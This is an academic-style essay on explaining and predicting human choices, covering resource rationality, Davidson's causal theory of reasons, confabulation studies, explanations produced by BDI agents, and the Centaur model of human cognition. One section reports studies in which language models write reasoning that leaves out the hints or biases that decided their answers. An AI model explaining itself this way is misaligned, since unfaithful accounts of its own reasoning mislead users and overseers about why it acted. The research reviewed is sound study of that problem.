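Suppose two buses leave from Ana's stop, and she has to change on either route. The number 7 reaches its interchange in 10 minutes and the number 12 reaches a different one in 14. If she considers only the first leg, she takes the 7. She could also look one step further and consider the connections. The connection from the 12 always takes 15 minutes, for a total of 29. The connection from the 7 takes 10 minutes, or 30 on the 30 per cent of mornings with roadworks. Ana has read the roadworks schedule and could work out whether today is one of those mornings.

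On a clear morning, looking ahead doesn't change Ana's choice, because the 7 is still quicker. During roadworks, the 7 takes 40 minutes in total, so switching to the 12 saves 11 minutes. Looking ahead therefore saves 0.3 × 11 = 3.3 minutes on average. Ana should do it if the effort bothers her less than 3.3 more minutes of travel would.

| Situation | Chance of roadworks | Saving if she switches | Average value of looking ahead |
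|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 30% | 11 minutes | 3.3 minutes |
| Roadworks are rarer | 5% | 11 minutes | 0.55 minutes |
| Roadworks cause less delay | 30% | 1 minute | 0.3 minutes |
| The 12 is always slower | 30% | none | 0 minutes |

If the effort of thinking is as bad for Ana as losing one minute, she should look ahead only in the situation in the top row. In the others, taking the 7 without thinking is the better policy, even though it will sometimes make her late.

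Doing this calculation every morning would take more effort than it saved, and the same problem arises in Bratman's question of when to reconsider a plan. The usual answer is that people learn from experience when thinking is worth the effort. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) tested this with a two-stage task in *When models matter* and concluded that the demands of the environment guide whether people plan or repeat past actions.

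In *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016), Wouter Kool, Fiery Cushman and Samuel Gershman found that planning gave participants little advantage in earnings on the original version of the two-step task. A participant who understood the task perfectly might reasonably have decided that planning wasn't worth the effort. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* uses data from both the original and a newer version in which planning increases earnings more.

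The two-step task also allows only one step of planning. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden et al., 2023) studied deeper planning using a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a row wins. Its model of a player searches through possible moves and replies, scores the resulting positions by features such as three pieces in a row, and drops lines of play that look poor. It also leaves out some features at random, as a distracted player might.

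The researchers fitted this model to people's moves to estimate how far ahead each person was looking. Stronger players looked further ahead, both in the laboratory and in a large set of games played on phones. They also remembered and reconstructed positions more accurately, so expertise involved more than planning depth. Resource rationality could explain the extra depth if practice reduces the effort each step of planning takes, but the study did not measure whether one more step would have been worth the effort.

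### Can a rational-agent model fit anything?

Critics object that a modeller who is free to choose what a person believes, what they want and how much effort each action takes can make any action look rational. Ana's walk to the station on Saturday would look rational if she believed that the library had moved, wanted to look at the trains, or found that checking her direction was not worth the effort.

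The claim that people are resource-rational rules out nothing until someone specifies how heavily to penalise mental effort. Suppose a person used one strategy when another would have brought a result worth 10 more. If the modeller gives the alternative an extra effort penalty of 11, the strategy the person used becomes the best available. The modeller can do the same for every other alternative.

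Several explanations in this section account for behaviour by supposing that people had a particular belief or desire. Feher da Silva and Hare attribute apparently model-free choices to false beliefs, and Vázquez-Millán and colleagues attribute apparent habits to people still wanting the reward. In both cases, the researchers checked the supposition without relying on the choices it was meant to explain. If false beliefs cause the effect, better instructions should remove it, but in the replication they did not. People who still want the reward should say so when asked to rate it, and to some extent they did.

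Costs of thinking can be tested too, as long as the modeller keeps them the same across situations. In the bus example, if Ana looked ahead when roadworks caused a short delay but not when they caused a long one, the model would be wrong whatever fixed cost the modeller had chosen. A stricter test would estimate the cost from her choices about buses and use the same number to predict how far she looks ahead in a board game.

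Van Opheusden and colleagues partly did this by using their model to predict response times and eye movements as well as moves. Other researchers have trained neural networks on the same game to measure how much predictable behaviour the planning model misses. The food-truck model of how observers interpret other people's behaviour passed a similar test when it needed little adjustment to locate hidden carts.

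The slips under time pressure are harder for the rational-agent model to explain. Rafei and colleagues made sure that participants had learned the new responses before the test, and the same people mostly gave the right answer when they had another half-second. Half a second was probably too short to think, but that explains only why people failed to work out the new response. To predict that they would give the old one, the model also needs a store of practised responses, which is neither a belief about the present task nor a goal.

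## Whether stated reasons are the causes of action

Ana told her colleague that she came by bus because the line was closed. But suppose a friend of hers rides the same bus every morning, and she had been looking for a chance to join him. Either reason would make the journey sensible, and the colleague wants to know which one she acted on.

Davidson argued in a 1963 paper, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), that a reason explains an action only if it caused the action. If he is right, Ana's answer is a claim about what caused her behaviour, and it can be false even though the line was closed.

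### Davidson's argument

Davidson starts with what he calls a primary reason, which consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. Ana, for example, wants to do whatever will get her to work and believes that taking the bus will. This attitude and belief show what appealed to her about taking the bus. But she would have had both even if she had taken it only to see her friend. A person can have a reason for an action and perform it, yet do so for a different reason. So showing that the action was reasonable given her beliefs and wants doesn't yet show that she acted because of them. Davidson thinks that the missing element is causation, and that his opponents have offered no other account that supplies it.

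Many philosophers were once convinced that reasons could not be causes of anything. *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the debate, gives Davidson most of the credit for overturning that consensus.

One objection was that causes are events, whereas wanting and believing are lasting states. Davidson replied that a bridge can collapse because of a structural defect, which is also a state. Besides, the beginning of a state is an event, and Ana's belief about the closure began when she heard the news.

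Others objected that causes require laws, and nobody knows a law connecting closed lines with bus journeys. Davidson answered that someone who sees a rock break a window can be certain of the cause without being able to predict which blows will break which windows. He thought that every case of cause and effect must fall under a law, but that the law may be stated in quite different terms, perhaps those of neurology.

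Another objection to treating reasons as causes was that people know their own reasons without evidence, whereas they need evidence to identify causes. Davidson grants that people seldom need evidence for their own reasons, but he denies that they are always right about them. He imagines someone who poisons Charles and wants both to save him pain and to get him out of the way. The poisoner may be wrong about which motive caused the act, particularly since the first is more flattering.

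Davidson did not think he had a complete definition, because a belief and a desire might cause an action in the wrong way, as they would if Ana's eagerness to catch the bus made her trip and fall through its open doors. Some philosophers reject the causal view. Carl Ginet, for example, holds that the intention accompanying an action determines which reason the person acted on, and that this intention need not have caused the action. Even on his view, there is a fact about which reason Ana acted on, and she could misreport it.

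### Stockings and swapped photographs

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) collected evidence that people often misreport what influenced them. In its best-known study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. The table gives the results of that study and three others.

| Possible influence | People in the study | Measured effect | What people reported |
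|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the stockings | 52 | The pair on the far right was chosen almost four times as often as the one on the far left | Nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied its effect when asked |
| Memorising word pairs such as "ocean-moon" | 81 | Related answers, such as the detergent Tide, rose from 10% to 20% | Almost nobody mentioned the pairs, though about a third accepted their influence when asked |
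| A passage about a messy crib in a sad story | 152 | None on the story's emotional impact | 86% of those who had read the passage said it increased the impact |
| The noise of a power saw during a film | 90 | None on ratings of the film | 55% of those who heard it said it had lowered a rating |

These people readily gave reasons for naming Tide, such as that their mothers used it or that they liked the box. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people in this position consult a general theory about what causes what. For example, a man asked why he enjoyed a party considers why people enjoy parties, decides that it is usually the company, and quickly checks that nobody he strongly dislikes was there.

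The main evidence for this suggestion is that when the researchers described some of the experiments to people who had not taken part, those people made predictions much like the participants' reports, including the mistakes. If Ana's account of her journey is no better than a stranger's guess, she may have arrived at it the same way the stranger did.

The studies have weaknesses, several of which Nisbett and Wilson point out. They picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about what would have an effect were no better than the participants'. Some shoppers may have known about the position effect and denied it to avoid looking silly. Position may also have been one influence among several, so a shopper who named a different one could have been right that it mattered more.

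Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, devised a way to detect when people give a reason for a choice that could not have been their actual reason. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it, but in three of the 15 pairs he used a conjuring trick to hand them the other one.

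Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13 per cent) at once. Counting those they reported later, they noticed no more than 26 per cent. They did no better when the faces were dissimilar, but somewhat better when they had unlimited time to choose.

Participants who missed a swap explained a choice they had not made. Some mentioned features that only the new face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Independent raters found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as the ones people gave for their real choices. *Choice Blindness in Financial Decision Making* (McLaughlin and Somerville, 2013) reports that the effect has since held up in experiments that accounted for attention, engagement and social pressure.

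A participant who chose a blonde cannot have chosen her for her dark hair, so at least some sincere reasons are invented, which psychologists call confabulation. Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that confabulation is the normal case and that true reports are the ones that need proof. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because the participants were holding false evidence about what they had chosen, and people explaining a choice usually aren't. A few participants gave reasons that fitted only the original face, such as praising a smile while looking at a solemn woman, so they had kept some memory of why they chose that face.

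### What people get right

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, studied a kind of choice whose reasons people might report more accurately. Participants made 100 choices each, always between two rental homes that differed in nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and traffic. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers compared these reports with the weights they estimated from the choices.

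The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 in a similar study of films. When 147 decision scientists were asked to predict the result for homes, their average guess was 0.44. Around half the people choosing homes relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82.

The researchers also repeated Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders. They showed each observer all of one participant's choices and paid the observer to work out the weights. The participants' own reports were more accurate than the observers' estimates, explaining twice as much of the variation in the weights for homes and five times as much for films. People therefore knew something about their choices that observers could not infer from common sense or a full record of those choices.

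They were worse at describing how they had combined the weights. Between 35 and 47 per cent correctly identified their method, such as considering only the most important feature, when about 17 per cent would be expected to do so by chance.

These conditions favoured accurate reports, because the experimenters listed every relevant feature and told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. Nobody asked about influences such as a home's position on the screen, so the results are compatible with the stocking study. Ana can probably report how she weighed cost against journey time, but she may not know that she tends to favour whichever route the app shows last.

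The psychologist Bertram Malle's theory of how people explain behaviour makes it easier to see how both could be true. Malle insists on the difference between intentional and unintentional behaviour, as *Self-Explaining Cognitive Agents*, a research project's wiki, notes. If Ana slips on the kerb, people just look for a cause. If she does something on purpose, they have three kinds of explanation to choose from:

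- **Reasons** are the beliefs, desires and likings in the light of which she acted. "The line was closed" is a reason.
- **Background causes** explain how she came to have those reasons. She may be in the habit of checking the news before she leaves home. She need not have thought about this habit when deciding.
- **Enabling factors** explain how she succeeded. The driver saw her running and waited.

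The position of the stockings seems to be a background cause, which may have led shoppers to think the last pair they examined was the best and so to choose it. If so, a shopper who said "better quality" gave her real reason without knowing where it came from. The pairs were identical, so her opinion was mistaken, but mistaken beliefs cause actions as readily as true ones. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) defends introspection similarly, arguing that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself.

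That defence is plausible for the stockings, although nobody has shown that shoppers formed the opinion before they chose. It does not work for the people with the swapped photographs, who cited features of a face they had rejected. Even if the defence is right about the stockings, the stated reason explains less than it seemed to, because anyone predicting the next shopper's choice would need to know the position of the stockings.

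### An explanation from the program's own record

A BDI agent can explain itself without relying on a general theory of why agents act, because it can keep a record of what it did and why. Suppose that the program for Ana's commute still has P1, for taking the train when the line is open, and P2, for taking the bus when it is closed, and that the programmer adds a plan for taking a taxi:

```
P6  +!reach(work) : line(closed)  <- call(taxi); take(taxi).
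```

The programmer has also stored a preference for cheaper journeys, which the program uses when more than one plan fits. When the colleague asks why it took the bus, the program finds `take(bus)` in its record, sees that the step came from P2, and looks up the rest:

| What the program looks up | What it finds | Its answer |
|---|---|---|
| The goal that triggered P2 | `reach(work)` | "I wanted to get to work." |
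| The belief that made P2 applicable | `line(closed)` | "I believed the line was closed." |
| Other plans for the same goal | P1 did not fit, but P6 did | "I could have taken a taxi." |
| The preference between P2 and P6 | cheaper journeys first | "I prefer the cheaper way." |

Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues describe such a mechanism in *Why Bad Coffee?*, using the example of an agent that fetches coffee. They draw on Malle's three types of reason: beliefs, desires and likings, which they call valuings. The explanation needs the valuing because the goal and the belief would have justified the taxi equally well. Plain AgentSpeak has no such preferences, so the true answer would be that P2 comes before P6 in the program. That answer would be faithful, meaning that it gives the actual cause of the action, but it wouldn't satisfy many colleagues.

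People often ask why an agent did one thing rather than another. Davies and Esfandiari's *Ex-Plan* answers such questions for AgentSpeak agents by examining their plans' triggers and contexts alongside a record of the run. If the colleague asks "Why the bus rather than the train?", the program can find the train in P1, determine that P1 had the right trigger, and report that its context failed because the agent did not believe the line was open.

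The record has to include when the agent held each belief. In the earlier trace, Ana took the bus even after hearing that the line had reopened. If the program consulted only its current beliefs, it would find `line(open)` and could not explain why Ana took the bus. With a dated record, it can report that it believed the line was closed when it adopted the plan and had no instruction to reconsider. Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues (2025), in *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency*, say that one question a formal description of an agent should answer is which beliefs, desires and intentions the agent held at a given moment.

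A programmer can also check that the stated belief was a cause. If she changes only `line(closed)` to `line(open)` before the first cycle and runs the program again, it takes the train. This is an easy way to test Davidson's requirement, which is hard to test in a person because no one can live the same morning twice with one belief changed.

### Which explanations people want

Studies of users have mostly examined which of these facts an agent should mention. In *Design and Evaluation of Explainable BDI Agents*, Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer (2010) worked on training simulations, where trainees learn more if they understand why the virtual characters act as they do. They asked 20 trainees which explanations they found most useful from four algorithms that used the agent's beliefs and goals in different ways. They discuss which type of explanation suits which conditions rather than choosing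 a single best one.

In *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, Winikoff and Sidorenko surveyed people about the mechanism from the coffee example. Participants were particularly likely to prefer explanations that included a valuing. The results also suggested that the single-factor explanations some earlier systems used are too short. If Ana's program said only "I believed the line was closed", people would probably like that less than an answer that also mentioned the cheaper fare.

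Both studies measured what people like or find useful. They don't show that the explanations helped anyone predict what the agent would do next. Users could also easily prefer a well-chosen false explanation. The shoppers' remarks about quality, for example, would presumably have satisfied most listeners.

The record also shows only why the program acted, which may not be why the person it models acts. Suppose a modeller interviews the real Ana, as Norling interviewed her Quake players, and writes plans based on her answers. Ana says that she takes the bus when the line is closed, but she actually takes it whenever her friend is on it and uses the closures as an excuse. The program's record will correctly show that it took the bus because it believed the line was closed. That explanation is false of Ana, and nothing in the record would reveal the mistake. Finding it would take evidence about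 Ana, such as what she does on a morning when the line is closed and her friend is away.

### When a language model explains itself

A language model will also give reasons for its answers if asked. The same network produces both the answer and the explanation, and nothing in its basic design ensures that the explanation describes how the network reached the answer. Researchers have tested such explanations much as Nisbett and Wilson tested people, by changing something that affects the answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it.

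In one test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, and wrote plausible reasoning for it even when it was wrong. Such biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, and the written reasoning almost never mentioned them.

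Later models learned to write long chains of reasoning before answering. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Much stronger models have since replaced both, so these percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The results do show that a model can write out long reasoning and still omit something that decided its answer.

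In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that the model's explanation of how it added two numbers did not match those steps. When the model added 36 and 59, one set of steps estimated the total while another worked out that the last digit must be 5. Asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, writing 5 and carrying the 1. It had presumably learned that description from texts in which people explain addition. Nisbett and Wilson's theory of human reports fits this case well, since the model gave the standard explanation for such a sum.

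There is also evidence that models can report some of what drives their choices. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary people, each with a different type of decision. "Macbeth", for instance, was always buying a flat. For each person, the researchers randomly set the weights of five features, such as ceiling height, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The training data included examples of the choices but not the weights.

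They then asked the model how heavily it was weighting each feature. Its reports correlated at 0.54 with the weights the researchers estimated from its choices. The correlation was only 0.10 for the original GPT-4o, without the training, so common sense about flats could not explain the result. The model also could not have inferred the weights from its earlier choices, because it never made choices and reported weights in the same session. When the researchers trained it on correct reports for half of the imaginary people, the correlation for the other half rose to 0.74.

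These figures resemble the human ones from the study of homes and films, but the two studies calculated them differently, and the human participants had not been trained to adopt someone else's preferences. Plunkett and colleagues also leave open whether the model was introspecting. Training on the choices may have taught it both to act on Macbeth's tastes and to describe them, without the descriptions drawing on whatever produces the choices. To find out, researchers would have to alter the internal state that produces the choices and see whether the reports changed too.

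### Is rationalising human-like?

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought* that simulated people should have explicit belief structures. They say that human justifications may be imperfect but still rest on memory, values and an understanding of causes, whereas a language model's are not anchored in any structured beliefs. They therefore reject the argument that, since people also make up reasons after the event, a language model that does so is a better model of a person than a BDI agent reading from a perfect record.

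The evidence supports the first half of their reply better than the second. People reported their own weights more accurately than an observer could, so they must have drawn on something in their own minds. But GPT-4o's reports about Macbeth were also connected to what it had learned to do. And when people praised the dark hair of a woman they had not chosen, their explanation was no more based on memory of the choice than the model's account of carrying the 1 was based on its actual calculation.

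Models and people both sometimes give the wrong reasons for what they do, but this isn't enough to show that models rationalise as people do. Human mistakes follow a pattern, in which people overlook the effect of the stockings' position and overrate the effect of the messy crib. A good model of human self-explanation should make the same mistakes in the same situations. A model trained on what people write might well do so, having picked up the same theories about what causes what. Even then, it would be a model of how Ana explains taking the bus, and she could give the same explanation whether she took it because of the closure or because of her friend.

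## Learned models that predict human choices

A neural network trained on shoppers' choices would probably learn that they favour the pair of stockings on the far right, even though no shopper mentioned position. It needs only a record of what people did, without their explanations. The best-known model of this kind is Centaur. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) tested it against psychologists' own models of the same experiments.

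### How to build a Centaur

Binz and colleagues started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable weights) that Meta had trained to predict the next piece of text. They then assembled Psych-101, a dataset of about 10.7 million choices made by 60,092 people in 160 psychological experiments. The experiments include gambling games, memory tests, sorting tasks and the two-step task.

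The researchers wrote out each person's whole session as text, starting with the instructions and then listing what the person saw, chose and received on every trial. In one experiment, for example, the text describes two slot machines, B and C, and then records that the person chose C and lost 8 points, chose B and got nothing, and chose B again and won 1 point.

During training, the model predicted each choice from all the text before it. The researchers counted its errors only on the choices, so it was not trained to predict the instructions or the payouts.

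They left Llama's own weights as they were and added small sets of new ones, called adapters, to its layers:

Y = XW + α × XL₁L₂

X is a layer's input, Y is its output, and W is Llama's weights for that layer. L₁ and L₂ are the new weights, and α scales their effect on the output. If a layer has 8,000 inputs and 8,000 outputs, W contains 64 million weights. L₁ maps the 8,000 inputs to 8 numbers and L₂ maps those to 8,000 outputs, so together they contain only 128,000 weights. The adapters increased the whole model's parameter count by 0.15 per cent. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

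Most of what Centaur can do, including its ability to handle new instructions, therefore comes from the text Llama had already been trained on. Nobody wrote rules for any of the 160 experiments, whereas an ACT-R modeller would have had to write some for each.

### Scoring the predictions

Binz and colleagues scored the models by negative log-likelihood (NLL), the average of minus the log of the probability that a model gave to each choice a person made. If a model gives Ana an 80 per cent chance of taking the train on Monday and a 30 per cent chance of taking the bus on Tuesday, and she does both, its NLL for the two days is the average of −log 0.8 and −log 0.3.

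NLL = −(ln 0.8 + ln 0.3) / 2 = (0.22 + 1.20) / 2 = 0.71

Lower is better, and giving each option 50 per cent would have scored 0.69. The model did slightly worse because the low probability it gave to the bus on Tuesday raised its score more than the good prediction on Monday lowered it. A model that gave 70 per cent to the train on Monday and 50 per cent to the bus on Tuesday would have scored 0.52. To score well, a model has to get the degree of uncertainty right as well as the most likely choice.

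### New people and new experiments

In the main test, the researchers trained Centaur on 90 per cent of the participants and had it predict the choices of the rest. It scored 0.44 on average, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for a set of 14 cognitive and statistical models, each designed for a particular kind of task. These scores mean that Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64 per cent to the choice a person made, and the cognitive models about 57 per cent. Centaur did better than the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments they covered.

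The average advantage is small by the usual statistical standards (0.18 standard deviations), but it is impressive because one model achieved it across so many tasks. Prospect theory, one of the competing models, is an influential account of how people choose between gambles, but it can't predict how they learn or plan.

These participants were new, but Centaur had been trained on data from many other people doing the same experiments. Three further tests changed the experiment too. The first used the two-step task with Feher da Silva and Hare's magic-carpet story, whereas the training data contained only a spaceship version. The second extended a two-option game in the training data to three options. The third used logic questions based on the American law school admission test, and the researchers had deliberately left logical reasoning out of Psych-101.

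| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Two-step task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Game with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Scores are comparable only within a row, because the tasks differ in how many answers are possible.

The cognitive model, whose parameters came from the two-option game, did very badly on the game with three options, where guessing at random would score 1.10. Similarly, the model for the magic-carpet version mixed model-based and model-free learning in proportions estimated from people who had read about spaceships. Psychologists would normally re-estimate such parameters for each new task, which would have improved the models' results. But Centaur had no training on the new tasks either, so the comparison is a fair test of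 transfer.

Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on six more kinds of experiment absent from the training data, including moral dilemmas and economic games. Centaur predicted people better than Llama in five of them. In the sixth, which involved a long series of decisions, the difference was too small to be statistically reliable. They found no sign that Llama had memorised the experiments from published papers. Versions of Llama that other developers had trained further for reasoning or following instructions did not predict people better than the original, so the improvement came from training on human choices, not from extra training in general.

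The method also works for a more complicated skill, understanding computer code. In *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026) used nine earlier studies in which people read code and, for instance, worked out its output or rated its readability. Centaur matched their answers more closely than Llama did, although it had been trained on much simpler tasks.

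### Where the advantage comes from

The cognitive models in the main comparison used one set of parameters for all participants. Centaur received the text of a participant's session so far, so if someone had avoided risky gambles for 20 trials, it could assign a higher probability to the safe option on the next trial.

The researchers could estimate a noise ceiling for two experiments, one on risky gambles and one on choosing between money now and money later. The ceiling is meant to be the best prediction any model could reach given the randomness in people's responses. Centaur went well above it because the usual estimate treats each choice separately and misses patterns that run through a session. When the researchers made Centaur predict each choice without the earlier ones, it only matched the cognitive models, at about half the ceiling. Its advantage in these two experiments therefore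 seems to have come from the person's earlier choices rather than from a better account of how people weigh their options.

The choice of competing models also limits what can be concluded from the learned model's better predictions. Besides prospect theory, the competitors included several models of learning from reward and a theory that people sort objects by their similarity to remembered examples. These are strong models of particular tasks, but they are not BDI agents, and lasting intentions play little part in most experiments of this kind. A model of Ana's commute would have to cover plans that she keeps for days, while each text in Psych-101 covers a single session.

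Centaur also helps predict how long people take to choose. People tend to respond more slowly when they are less certain which option to choose, so the researchers measured how evenly Centaur spread its probabilities over the options and compared this with nearly four million human response times. A statistical model based on this measure accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in response times, against 77 per cent for one based on the cognitive models' probabilities and 75 per cent for one based on Llama's.

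Centaur's internal activity was also better than Llama's at predicting the brain activity recorded in scans of 94 people doing the two-step task. For people reading short sentences, the improvement over Llama was tiny. Neither result shows that Centaur and the brain reach a choice by the same steps.

### Letting Centaur play

In the tests so far, Centaur predicted one choice at a time from a real person's history. Binz and colleagues consider open-loop simulation much more demanding, because the model has to build on its own earlier choices.

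Centaur first played a game with two slot machines that measures how people explore. Its simulated players averaged 54.1 points, and human players averaged 52.8. Centaur also tried the machine it had less information about roughly as often as people do, which many language models fail to do. In the two-step task, its runs matched the range of human players as well as the average player.

The last simulation used a study in which participants guessed what another player would do in four economic games. The other player was sometimes a person and sometimes an artificial agent whose choices had matching statistics. Centaur guessed correctly 64 per cent of the time for people and 35 per cent for the artificial agent. The human participants had also predicted people better than the agent. Centaur's poor performance on the agent counts in favour of it as a model of people, because a program that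 was only good at finding patterns might have done well on both.

There were only three simulations, and both the slot-machine game and the two-step task were in Centaur's training data. The simulations show that Centaur can generate realistic sessions of experiments it has learned from, but not that it could simulate a year of Ana's mornings.

### Why a helpful assistant is a worse model of people

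Psych-101 consists mostly of experiments on learning and decision-making, and most of its participants came from rich Western countries. A larger collection, Psych-201, contains nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 people and covers more kinds of experiment and a wider range of ages and nationalities. Binz, Akata and colleagues used it in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) to compare language models before and after the training stage that turns them into useful assistants.

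The earlier version, known as the base model, predicted people better in almost every direct comparison with versions trained to follow instructions, reason step by step, or handle images. The differences were small, averaging between 0.07 and 0.14 standard deviations, but they have grown. In the Qwen family of models, the gap for instruction-following versions rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, while the base models got better at predicting people.

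Assistants may predict people less accurately than base models because they give more extreme probabilities and so miss the randomness in human behaviour. But their single best guess was also right less often, so this can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suggest that base models pick up human errors from human writing, and that developers then train the models to give correct answers instead. For example, an assistant that has learned to recommend the quickest route will be poor at predicting someone who takes a slower one out of habit. The gap was widest for tasks involving reasoning and language.

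Many researchers try to make an assistant more human-like by describing a person for it to imitate, with details such as age, nationality and education. Binz and colleagues tested this by putting such details before each person's session, in the form of an interview, and found that they barely improved predictions of what that individual did. The details did not help even in studies of children and adolescents, where age is known to make a difference. This is a reason for caution about asking a chatbot to stand in for a particular person. However, the comparison covered only models that anyone can download, so it didn't directly test the leading commercial assistants.

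Further training can make a model more human-like. On Psych-201 experiments that it was not trained on, Centaur predicted people's behaviour better than its base model did, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations.

Other teams have trained Be.FM on the behavioural science literature and Socrates on large social surveys that include respondents' demographic information. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) reports that a further stage of training using this information improved Socrates's predictions of individual answers. Demographic details may therefore be more useful in training than in a prompt.

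### How large a model has to be

Oh and Gobet asked whether Centaur needed 70 billion parameters. They trained fourteen models with 135 million to 14 billion parameters on Psych-101, and also varied the width of the adapters. An adapter's width is the number of values to which its first set of new weights reduces a layer's inputs. Centaur used a width of 8.

| Adapter width | Model size needed to match Centaur |
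|---|---|
| 4 | 8 billion |
| 8 | 3 billion |
| 16 | 1.7 billion |
| 32 or more | 0.6 billion |

A model less than a hundredth of Centaur's size was enough to predict the choices of new people in familiar experiments. Training on human choices lowered the NLL by 0.19 on average, while going from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters lowered it by only another 0.02. More data of the same kind would not have helped much either. Each doubling of the number of participants improved the largest model by less, from 0.016 for the first doubling to 0.008 for the last. Every training set included all 160 experiments, so these figures don't show what a wider variety of experiments would add.

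Model size still mattered for new experiments. The eight models that Oh and Gobet concentrated on had scored between 0.51 and 0.54 on Psych-101. On 18 unfamiliar experiments from Psych-201, their scores ranged from 0.79 to 1.03, and the largest model in each family did best. Only three of the fourteen models trained on human choices beat a 14-billion-parameter model without that training. A small model can evidently learn to predict what people do in familiar tasks, but its predictions in unfamiliar tasks depend heavily on what it learned before it was trained on human choices.

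Oh and Gobet also removed parts of the text to see what the models relied on. They regard the models as useful instruments but not as theories, because the models specify no mechanism and do not explain how a person produces a choice. In their view, a learned model estimates how much of the behaviour in an experiment is predictable at all. If it predicts Ana's choices much better than an explicit model does, the explicit model has missed something predictable in her behaviour.

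### The argument for putting prediction first

A defender of learned models can reply that this asks the wrong thing of them, because an explanation of why Ana took the bus is useful largely for helping us predict what she will do at the next closure. If two psychologists disagree about her reasons but neither can predict her choices, it is unclear what either has learned.

Yarkoni and Westfall give a statistical reason to take forecasts more seriously. Suppose researchers study 50 people and fit an equation that relates some behaviour to 20 measurements, each only weakly related to it. On average, the equation will appear to explain 45 per cent of the variation in that sample, but it will explain only about 2 per cent in new people. The rest of the apparent success comes from chance patterns in the original sample, for which the researchers can still give a convincing explanation. Testing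 a model on people whose data were not used to fit it guards against this mistake, and also lets researchers compare very different models by the same measure.

Researchers can use prediction to answer a question about the mind without a theory of the mechanism. Yarkoni and Westfall describe an experiment by Rissman and colleagues, who scanned people's brains while they looked at faces, some of which they had seen an hour earlier. From the scans, the researchers could predict with up to 90 per cent accuracy whether someone believed they had seen a face, but they could not reliably predict whether the person had seen it. That is a good reason not to use such scans in court as proof of what a witness remembers.

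*Putting Psychology to the Test* argues that psychologists can go on using a faulty method for years without the data revealing the fault, whereas bridges fall down when civil engineers get their calculations wrong.

Even so, Yarkoni and Westfall want psychologists to shift some of their effort towards prediction without abandoning explanation. They accept that controlled experiments are still the best way to establish causes, and that prediction should not be an end in itself outside applied work. They also point out that a false model can predict better than a true one, because the true model may have too many parameters to estimate accurately from a small sample, while a simpler model makes more stable predictions.

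Hofman and colleagues argue that researchers need not choose between explaining and predicting. According to a summary from Watts's Computational Social Science Lab, they sort research into four kinds by whether it aims to explain or predict and whether it involves changing the situation. In Ana's town, researchers could describe how commuters travel now, estimate how a closure changes their journeys, or forecast next Monday's passenger numbers assuming nothing changes. The fourth kind, which Hofman and colleagues call integrative modelling and consider rare, would use knowledge of causes to predict what commuters will do in a closure unlike any before.

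Hofman and colleagues argue that explanation and prediction improve each other. Testing predictions shows how much of the behaviour a known cause accounts for, and attention to causes produces models that are more likely to stay accurate when circumstances change. *Prediction and explanation in social systems*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, argues that social life may be predictable only up to a point, and that researchers need to know this limit before they can judge any model's accuracy. If Ana chooses partly at random, even a perfect account of her reasons will fail to predict some of her journeys.

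Critics object to treating a predictive model as an explanation, which advocates of prediction mostly don't do. In *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*, Del Giudice warns against doing so without considering what the model's makers gave up for accuracy. Such models are often deliberately unrealistic or too complicated to interpret. The reply to explicit designs that was set out at the start needs the stronger premise that once a model predicts and reproduces behaviour, nothing remains to explain. Centaur's makers don't accept that premise. They have used Centaur to improve a model that people can read, and they say the next step is to turn Centaur into a theory of cognition.

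## Tests of whether learned models explain or only predict

Whether Centaur can lead to a theory of cognition depends partly on how it makes its predictions. It might predict people well because it has captured how they remember, learn and plan, or merely because it uses their tendency to repeat their last key press. An average score can't distinguish these possibilities, so critics have looked for tests where the two would produce different results.

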